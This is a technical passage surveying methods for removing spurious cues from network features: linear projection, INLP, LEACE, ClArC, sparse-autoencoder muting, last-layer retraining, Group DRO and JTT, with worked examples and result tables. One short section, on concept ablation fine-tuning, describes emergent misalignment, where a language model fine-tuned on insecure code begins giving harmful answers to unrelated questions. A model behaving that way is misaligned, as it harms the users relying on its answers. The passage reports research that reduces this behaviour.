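Adversarial training changes an encoder gradually and does not guarantee that a new probe will fail to detect the cue. A projection layer can delete a direction from a trained network's features with one matrix multiplication. How well this removes the cue depends on whether the network stores the cue along a single direction and whether that is the direction deleted.

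### Subtracting one component

Researchers usually estimate the direction from examples labeled for the cue. They can train a linear probe to predict the cue and take its weight vector, or subtract the average features of images without the cue from those of images with it. Either result is called a *concept activation vector* (CAV), meaning a direction that represents a human-chosen concept.

With $u$ for the direction, scaled to length 1, the projection is

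$$x'=x-(u\cdot x)\,u=(I-uu^{\top})\,x.$$

It measures how far the feature vector $x$ extends along $u$ and subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose a network has two features. The signal, frog or bird, changes them along the direction $(1,0)$, and the background changes them along $(0.6,0.8)$. The two directions overlap, since $(1,0)\cdot(0.6,0.8)=0.6$. Deleting the background's direction therefore changes the signal's direction too:

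$$(1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.64,-0.48).$$

The squared length of the result is $0.64^2+0.48^2=0.64$, so removing the cue's direction also removes 36% of the signal's squared length. The share removed equals the squared cosine of the angle between the signal and cue directions. It is zero at a right angle and one half at 45 degrees.

With $s=\pm1$ for the animal and $b=\pm1$ for the background, a picture's features are $s(1,0)+b(0.6,0.8)$. A frog in a swamp is at $(1.6,0.8)$ and a frog against the sky is at $(0.4,-0.8)$. Projection moves both to $(0.64,-0.48)$ and all birds to the opposite point. The features no longer depend on the background, and a classifier can still separate frogs from birds perfectly, although the two groups are now closer together.

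However, the old classifier may not work on the projected features. For example, a classifier with weights $(1,2)$ gives a frog in a swamp a score of 3.2 and classifies it correctly. After projection, it gives every frog a score of $-0.32$ and misclassifies them all as birds. Retraining the classifier on the projected features fixes this.

### When the cue and the label go together

The example assumed that the background's direction was known. In the running example of 1,000 pictures, where the background matches the animal 98% of the time, estimating it is harder because most swamp pictures also show a frog. The average swamp picture is at

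$$0.96\,(1,0)+(0.6,0.8)=(1.56,0.8),$$

and the average sky picture is at the opposite point. Scaled to length 1, the difference of means is $(0.89,0.46)$, which is about halfway between the signal and the cue. Projecting along it removes 79% of the signal's squared length and leaves 19% of the cue's. Apart from a constant factor, the only thing left in the features is $s-0.96\,b$, the same output that a linear main network would learn under ReBias's independence penalty.

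Comparing pictures with the same label avoids the error. Subtracting the features of frogs against the sky from those of frogs in swamps gives exactly the background's direction, but there are only ten pictures of frogs against the sky to estimate it from.

### INLP repeats the projection

A single projection along a probe's weight vector disables that probe, but a new probe can often find the cue along another direction. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, therefore repeats three steps:

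1. Train a linear classifier to predict the cue from the current features.
2. Project the features so that this classifier's output no longer varies.
3. Return to step 1, and stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing.

For a cue with two values, each round removes one dimension. To debias a whole network, the team applies the combined projection to the encoder's output and retrains the last layer.

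"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tested INLP on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. A linear classifier could initially separate typically male words from typically female ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of training a linear classifier and removing the direction it used, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still scored 85.0%.

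Most of those rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared them with a single projection along the difference of means, which protected against linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the similarities between other words less. A probe's weight vector usually differs in direction from the difference of means because it also depends on how the features vary together. Deleting the probe's direction can therefore leave part of that difference in the features, where the next probe can detect it.

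A probe trained to predict the cue can also rely on the signal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the cue has its own features that predict it perfectly. Their theorem covers probes trained to maximise the *margin*, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the signal also predicts the correct cue value for those nearest examples, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the trained probe uses it.

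The resulting projection can damage a classifier that had no shortcut. Suppose the features are $(s,b)$ and the probe's direction is $(0.71,0.71)$, halfway between the two axes. Before the projection, a classifier that uses only the first feature outputs $s$. After it, that feature becomes $(s-b)/2$, so the output depends on the background and is 1 for a frog against the sky but 0 for a frog in a swamp.

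Kumar and colleagues confirmed this by applying INLP to clean classifiers whose weights they kept fixed. One task was to detect number words in a sentence, with sentence length as the cue. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster the more strongly length and label were correlated. Stopping early did not help. In one case, where the cue matched the label in 80% of examples, changing only the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the round when accuracy began to drop. On natural language inference, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Retraining the last layer might have recovered some of the loss, but Kumar and colleagues reasonably propose, as a minimum test, that a removal method should not make a clean classifier use the cue.

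### LEACE equalises the means

*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) replaces INLP's rounds with one calculation. Its basis is a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). No linear probe can predict the cue better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the cue:

$$\mathbb E[X\mid Z=z]=\mathbb E[X]\quad\text{for every }z.$$

Here $X$ stands for the features and $Z$ for the cue. One half of the proof uses the fact that for a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average output. A linear probe's average output over a group is its output at the group's mean. If all groups have the same mean, the probe can therefore do no better than one that gives every example the same output.

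Many projections satisfy the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the features least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new vectors. For a cue with two values, its formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two group means, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Like the simple projection, it subtracts a multiple of $\delta$, but the amount also depends on the other features.

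Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first feature's mean differs between swamp and sky pictures. The simple projection sets the first feature to 0 for every picture, an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second feature, which is unrelated to the background. This is the best linear estimate of the first feature from the second, and the average squared change is 0.36.

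In one experiment, researchers used INLP and LEACE to try to erase each word's part of speech, which had 18 possible values, from BERT's features. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance, whereas LEACE deleted 17 dimensions.

LEACE also reduced gender bias in a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. The typical gap between how often it recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased features raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158, probably because LEACE equalises the mean features of women and men overall, not within a profession such as nursing.

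### What a linear guarantee leaves behind

The frog data show how much can survive. The leftover feature $s-0.96\,b$ satisfies LEACE's condition, since it averages zero for swamps and for sky:

| Background | Frogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Swamp | 490 at 0.04 | 10 at −1.96 |
| Sky | 10 at 1.96 | 490 at −0.04 |

A linear probe trained with the logistic loss learns nothing from this feature, because ten large errors cancel 490 small gains. A small non-linear network could learn which of the four values belong to which background and classify every picture correctly. Even the simple rule "positive means swamp" classifies 98% of the pictures correctly. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

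*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a cue remained in the features of four image networks after erasure with LEACE. It used 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute as the task and the other as the cue to erase. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the cue had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new faces, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small non-linear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A linear probe at chance on the fitting data is therefore not evidence that the cue is gone.

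They also proved that LEACE conflicts with accuracy when the cue and label are associated. This is a linear form of the conflict that affects ReBias and adversarial layers. After LEACE, every linear score has the same average over swamp pictures as over sky pictures. Since most swamp pictures show frogs, a score that still separates frogs from birds can have equal averages only if it also varies with the background among animals of the same kind.

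Their solution, a variant called TC-LEACE, equalises the means separately within each label and so deletes up to two directions instead of one. Ravfogel and colleagues had already used a similar idea in some INLP experiments, training each round's probe on examples of a single class. He and colleagues tested both versions of LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays, with collapsed lungs as the task and chest drains as the cue. About 88% of the X-rays with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs on new patients:

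| Measurement | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, non-linear network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Drain, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse without hiding the drain any better than TC-LEACE. Performance fell most for patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain. After LEACE, the AUC for telling them from patients with neither was about 0.61, while the AUC for patients with a collapsed lung but no drain was still 0.81.

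Some of the original 0.907 may come from the drain shortcut, so a lower score is not necessarily bad. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on patients without a drain (0.854 against 0.808), where the shortcut cannot help. On CelebA, where most pairs were only weakly associated, TC-LEACE had an advantage only for the strongly associated pairs.

Neither version stops non-linear readers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to do so by replacing INLP's linear classifier with a small neural network. If $g(x)$ is this probe's score, positive for one cue value and negative for the other, each step moves a feature vector to

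$$x-\frac{g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla g(x),$$

the nearest point where a linear approximation of the probe is undecided. With a linear probe, this is INLP's projection. With a non-linear one, each example moves in its own direction. The guarantee is lost, because a different probe may still succeed. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear reader without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

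### Projecting or penalising in the ClArC methods

The ClArC methods ("class artifact compensation") apply the same ideas to artefacts in images. A person who has found an artefact, such as a coloured plaster next to skin lesions, marks pictures with and without it, and these give a CAV. P-ClArC, by Christopher Anders and co-workers, then projects at inference time and leaves the network's weights alone. Instead of setting the component along the CAV $h$ to zero, it sets it to the average for clean pictures, $\bar x_{\text{clean}}$:

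$$x'=x-\big(h\cdot(x-\bar x_{\text{clean}})\big)\,h.$$

This matters because the later layers have never seen pictures with a value of zero there if clean pictures average 5.

RR-ClArC, the method that *From Hope to Safety* (2023) proposes, leaves the features in place and fine-tunes the network to respond less to the artefact. It adds a penalty to the classification loss, where $z$ is the network's output as a function of the features:

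$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_x z(x)\cdot h\big)^2.$$

The product in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the features move along the CAV. For the linear classifier with weights $(1,2)$ and the cue direction $(0.6,0.8)$, this rate is 2.2. With weights $(0.8,-0.6)$, the rate is zero and every frog still gets a positive score, so for a linear classifier a strong penalty has the same effect as projecting and retraining.

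In deeper networks the two can differ, because fine-tuning also adjusts the layers that follow. In the experiments in *From Hope to Safety*, RR-ClArC, which uses the penalty, reached the best compromise between accuracy on clean and on biased images. The other ClArC methods usually improved accuracy on images with the artefact but only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to it. *From Hope to Safety* attributes the remaining loss of accuracy on clean images to overlap between the artefact's direction and useful concepts.

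Both methods depend on a person to name the artefact and on the CAV to represent it. Several recent methods need less human input, so something else has to determine what counts as spurious.

### Taking CLIP's main directions as the cue

Detectors of AI-generated images often start from CLIP, whose features mainly describe what a picture shows. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* that fine-tuned detectors still group faces by identity, and that misclassified images have a larger share of their features in the directions that separate identities. Their method, *Geometric Semantic Decoupling*, suppresses such directions while the detector trains.

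A frozen copy of CLIP processes the same images as the detector. Singular value decomposition finds the 64 directions along which the frozen copy's features extend most, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. In each of the last four layers, the method replaces the detector's features $x$ by

$$x-\lambda\,VV^{\top}x,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+c)}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the features' squared length that lies in those 64 directions, and $a$ and $c$ are learned for each layer. An image whose features mostly describe content thus loses more of them.

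The detector was trained on images from one generator, ProGAN, and averaged 97.3% accuracy over 19 test sets, most of them from other generators. The best earlier method scored 94.6%, and a CLIP detector without the module scored 74.6%. When trained on Stable Diffusion images instead, the detector averaged 93.8% over eight generators, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. However, it was well behind two older detectors on Midjourney images (84.7% against 91.5%).

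The evidence that these gains come from removing content is weaker. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.05 leaves 95% of the suppressed component in place, yet average accuracy on five face-forgery tests was still 83.0%, compared with 84.2% for the full method. Projecting identity directions out of frozen CLIP features and training only a linear classifier raised performance on two unfamiliar datasets by less than 1.5 points.

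Shuai and colleagues delete the dominant directions in CLIP's features, without using labels or choosing directions by hand. They assume that these directions represent an image's content, and that content is irrelevant to whether the image is fake. This is reasonable for detecting fake images, but in a frog classifier the same rule would delete the features needed to recognize a frog. The assumption is disputed even in fake-image detection, since Effort, the best earlier method on the Stable Diffusion benchmark, is designed to preserve CLIP's dominant directions.

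### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of units, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the original vector from that list. Each unit is meant to stand for one recognisable property, even if the original features mix several. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues calculate how strongly each unit correlates with the presence of the cue, set the top 1% of units to zero, and pass the reconstructed features to the unchanged classifier.

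People specify which cue is spurious by labelling it in a small number of pictures. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of projection with that of retraining the last layer, using the same 25 or 200 labelled pictures per group. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which a coloured plaster appears with half of the benign lesions but almost none of the malignant ones.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Muting, 25 | Last layer, 25 | Muting, 200 | Last layer, 200 |
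|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 57.0 |

Muting has a clear advantage when labels are scarce and the network is a ResNet-50. With AlexNet, an older and simpler network, it did worse than retraining the last layer in three of the four comparisons. The cue may be harder to isolate in AlexNet's features.

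The method worked about as well with labelled pictures from only one class, such as benign lesions with and without plasters. That makes sense, because the label is constant within one class and so cannot be mistaken for the cue. Accuracy stayed almost the same until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the units. They take this as a sign of stable separation between cue and signal, but it could also mean that most units hardly affect the prediction.

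### Using the network's own errors

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use no cue labels in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. They cut images into patches and decompose the network's features for these patches into a few non-negative directions per class, such as one for bird parts and one for open water. For each misclassified image, they change the features, not the weights, by one gradient step towards the right answer and record which directions appear or disappear.

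A waterbird on land already has the shape of a waterbird. If the network calls it a landbird, the step that corrects this mistake tends to add water. For a landbird that the network calls a waterbird, the correction tends to take water away. A direction's bias score is

$$S=\tfrac12\big(E_{\text{missed}}+E_{\text{false alarm}}\big),$$

where the first term is the net share of missed members of the class for which the step switches the direction on, and the second is the net share of false alarms for which the step switches it off. The method suppresses all directions with a score above 0.55 at test time, much as P-ClArC would.

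Suppressing the cue's directions raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Suppressing the same number of random directions gave 43.7% on Waterbirds and 45.4% on CelebA. On coloured digits, suppression did not help and sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy, which fell from 31.2% to 15.0% when the images used to find the directions had random colours. The method also at least partly fails the test that Kumar and colleagues propose, because it lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to between 75% and 83% in networks trained on digits without a colour cue.

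The network's mistakes determine the direction, so the method finds whatever would correct them, spurious or not. On CelebA, several of the directions described hair and were only weakly related to gender, the annotated cue. Hair length may be a shortcut for "blond", but a direction that responds to hair could easily include its colour, which is the signal. Vitry and colleagues also used cue annotations to choose the threshold of 0.55, by checking which Waterbirds directions covered the background.

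### Ablating concepts while a language model learns

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* for language models. They decompose the model's internal features with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, and choose the directions that seem to represent unwanted concepts. They project these directions out throughout fine-tuning, so gradient descent cannot lower the loss by relying on them. One of their test cases was emergent misalignment, where a model that learns a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

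The method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was learning. It needs no examples of situations in which the model might later misbehave. People still have to interpret the directions and judge which are unwanted, and the model can still use any concept they overlook or misread.

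## Reweighting examples and retraining the last layer

ReBias, adversarial layers and projections all change the features, on the assumption that the problem lies there. A competing explanation is that the features often already contain enough of the intended signal, but the final classifier gives the shortcut too much weight. If so, refitting that one linear layer should provide most of the benefit of a debiasing module.

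### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed training data. This needs no cue labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the final classifier.
3. Take held-out examples with cue labels. Keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
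4. Fit a new linear classifier to the frozen features of these balanced examples.

There are usually few balanced examples and many features, so step 4 includes a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. The team repeats the last two steps ten times with different random draws and averages the resulting weights.

The frog data show why balance matters. Suppose the features are $s=\pm1$ for the animal and $b=\pm1$ for the background, and the classifier outputs $s+wb$, with the signal's weight held at 1. When the background matches the label 98% of the time, the average logistic loss is

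$$0.98\log\big(1+e^{-(1+w)}\big)+0.02\log\big(1+e^{-(1-w)}\big).$$

The loss is lowest at $w\approx3.0$, where a frog against the sky scores $1-3=-2$ and the model classifies it as a bird. With equal groups and the same features, both coefficients are 0.5 and the loss is lowest at $w=0$.

The table compares DFR with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which trains the whole network using a cue label for every training example. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

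| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

DFR matches Group DRO while using cue labels only for the validation set. It lowers average accuracy by about four points on data like the training data, where the cue helps.

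### Where the signal in biased features comes from

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for the signal more directly. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with a weaker or stronger link between bird and background, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test | Birds on grey |
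|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, yet it recognised birds about as well as the other networks when the background was removed.

These networks started from ImageNet weights, however, so the signal may have come from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted just the last layer to balanced Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, and training the encoder on Waterbirds first raised it to 92.9%. They reasonably conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features.

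Better evidence comes from small networks without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with a simple cue in the top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and the signal in the bottom half, similar to those Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the cue always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier could still recover the signal from the network's features if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or a truck. When 1% or 5% of the examples conflicted with the cue, the classifier could recover all three kinds of signal almost as well as it could from a network trained without the cue. This fits the theory that a network eventually learns the signal if a fixed share of examples conflict with the cue.

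Izmailov and colleagues then asked what determines the quality of the features. They trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on satellite images, then refitted each network's last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with average accuracy before it. The best network, a large ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Its gains over a ResNet-50 are larger than the differences between most debiasing methods.

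Regularisation mattered less. On CelebA, networks trained without *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it. The penalty had apparently changed how the classifier used the features without improving the features. Refitting rarely helped on chest X-rays, an exception to the general pattern.

### Signals that a new last layer cannot recover

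A linear classifier can change how much each feature counts, but it cannot separate signals mixed within a single feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting (DFR) to the ISIC skin-lesion photographs. They pasted coloured plasters onto images of some malignant lesions to create the missing group of malignant lesions with plasters.

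| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no plaster | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, plaster | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no plaster | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, plaster | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst at the start. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a plaster became the new worst group. Accuracy rose for both malignant groups and fell for both benign groups. Lowering the threshold for calling a lesion malignant would have the same effect, and refitting on equal numbers of each class tends to lower that threshold when the model was first trained on over seven times as many benign lesions as malignant ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from a lower threshold rather than from less reliance on plasters.

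They also mapped which parts of a picture activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the plaster. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but switched to the plaster when there was one, and DFR kept some of these. A single weight on such a feature cannot keep its response to the lesion while removing its response to the plaster. The maps are only suggestive, since researchers disagree about how accurately they show what a network uses.

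Another possibility is that the encoder discards part of the signal before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore let the new classifier use features from every layer. They first fit a linear classifier to all these features on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They then score each feature by the length of its weight vector, keep the highest-scoring ones, and fit a new classifier to those.

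| Dataset | DFR, last layer | DFR, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |

The evidence for a lost signal is weak. The gain on skin lesions is smaller than the spread between runs (2.6 points for ordinary DFR), and accuracy on Waterbirds fell. Most of the selected features also came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more came from early layers, perhaps because simple cues are easy to read there.

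### Group DRO and the need to underfit

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) attacks the weighting problem while the whole network trains. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g\in G}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Training only on the current worst group would make the network lurch from one group to another, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After each batch, it updates these weights by

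$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\gamma\ell_g}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\gamma\ell_h}},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\gamma$ a step size, and then takes a gradient step on $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0 and 0.1. With $\gamma=0.1$, the first group's weight rises from 50% to 87% in ten batches if the losses stay the same.

Minimising the largest group loss fails if the network can memorise its training data. The training loss then approaches zero for every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the largest loss is no more informative than the average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports worst-group test accuracy with standard settings, with a weight penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, and with early stopping.

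| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Under standard settings, Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds but nothing on CelebA. Strong regularisation helped Group DRO and hurt ordinary training. A network that cannot fit every training example will make errors somewhere, and ordinary training leaves them in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss.

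Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In one Group DRO network for Waterbirds, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, the developer can add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. The addition is nearly eight times as large for the smallest group, which has 56 pictures, as for the largest, which has 3,498 pictures of landbirds on land.

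Group DRO protects only the groups it is given. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that it can leave an omitted group worse off than ordinary training would. In a hospital, the omitted group might be patients with a disease subtype that nobody has thought to label.

### Balancing groups, classes or neither

A simpler option is to discard data until the groups are equal in size. On Waterbirds, this leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 of the 4,795 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues quote results in which an ImageNet-pretrained network fine-tuned on such subsets still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA.

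Balancing only the classes requires no cue labels, but how well it works depends on the dataset. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) ran DFR with class labels alone on half of the validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 90.3% on Waterbirds but 72.2% on CelebA. Gourabathina and colleagues obtained similar figures, 89.0% and 73.7%.

The difference comes from how the groups are distributed in each dataset. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In CelebA, 94% of the blond faces are women's, so if the held-out faces have the same mix, a class-balanced set contains only about 3% blond men. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, class balancing still raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 45.6% to 72.2%. Much of DFR's gain on CelebA may therefore come from correcting the shortage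 of blond faces rather than from weakening the link between blond hair and gender.

Balancing can also lower worst-group accuracy. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records, Gourabathina and colleagues found that class-balanced sampling reduced it from 72.1% to 45.6%, with a spread of 18 points between runs. The same technique reached 75.8% when they could use one known attribute, such as race, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that training with class or group weights often needs early stopping, because worst-group accuracy declines later in training. Refitting the last layer afterwards removed most of the difference between early and late stopping, because the networks stopped late still represented the intended features and had only put too much weight on the shortcut.

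### Using a first model's errors to guess the groups

If nobody has labelled the cue, a network that has learned the shortcut can help find the conflicting examples, because it gets them wrong.

*Learning from Failure* (LfF) trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that favours examples it already finds easy. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,r}}{r},$$

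with $r$ between 0 and 1. Its gradient is $p^{\,r}$ times that of the usual loss. With $r=0.7$, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its influence and one with $p=0.1$ keeps 20%, so the network commits itself to the shortcut. The second network trains with the usual loss, and each example has the weight

$$W=\frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B+\log p_D},$$

where $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the biased and the debiased network give to the correct label. For a frog against the sky with $p_B=0.05$ and $p_D=0.4$, the weight is 0.77. For a frog in a swamp with $p_B=0.98$ and $p_D=0.8$, it is 0.08.

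*Just Train Twice* (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed as a simpler alternative, separates the two stages. It trains an ordinary network for a few passes through the data and collects the set $E$ of training examples that the network misclassifies. A second network then trains from the start on

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i.$$

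In the example of 1,000 frogs and birds, a first network that uses only the background misclassifies exactly the 20 conflicting pictures. Setting $\lambda_{\text{up}}=49$ then balances the groups as before, but without any cue labels.

Liu and colleagues report that, across two image and two text datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. It reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. But they used group labels in the validation data to choose $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the length of the first stage. When Gourabathina and colleagues chose these settings by worst-class accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA. The CelebA result was nine points below ordinary training in the same comparison.

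Examples can also enter the error set because their labels are wrong. Suppose someone has labelled 10 of the 490 frogs in swamps as birds, and 10 of the 490 birds against the sky as frogs. The background-only network classifies these 20 images correctly, but they count as errors, so half of the error set now consists of wrong labels. Although only 2% of the original labels are wrong, after copying the second network is trained on frogs in swamps labelled "bird" 490 times and "frog" 480 times, so the correction teaches it false labels.

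Difficult examples cause the same problem even when they are correctly labelled. In work on their method CHORD, Li and colleagues balanced CelebA directly by an ordinary network's errors and retrained the classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 44.4%, slightly below the 47.2% of ordinary training. The first stage must also stop at the right time, because a network trained for too long memorises the conflicting examples and makes no errors on them. Qiu and colleagues' experiments showed that stopping early does not always work either.

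### Methods that need no group labels

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 search the features for shortcuts instead of relying on errors alone, and are tuned without group labels.

*ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng and colleagues, starts from pictures of different classes that the network assigns to the same class. Whatever these pictures share in the features is a candidate shortcut. The method learns a few directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and projects each feature vector $v$ onto them:

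$$v_{\text{cut}}=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v.$$

The method trains $A$ so that the existing classifier gives its old answer, right or wrong, from $v_{\text{cut}}$ alone. It then retrains the last layer to minimise the ratio of the loss on the full features to the loss on the projections, which favours a low loss on the former and a high loss on the latter. An ablation on chest X-rays raises doubts about this explanation, since the method still helped when the directions were random.

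*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced *NSF*, which averages the features of each class and flags every example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. It then takes the midpoint between the flagged and unflagged examples of a class as an estimate of what the class would look like without the cue, and learns to shrink the features that keep examples away from that estimate. Finally, it retrains the classifier with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged examples.

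In the team's simplified model, this works only if the cue is strong enough. If $\rho$ is the share of aligned examples and the cue is $B$ times as large as the signal in the features, the condition is

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1.$$

When 98% of examples are aligned, $B$ must exceed 1.02 for the method to flag anything. It would therefore flag nothing in the running example, where the cue and the signal both have size 1. When 60% are aligned, the cue has to be 2.24 times as large as the signal. A weaker cue may still do harm without being detected.

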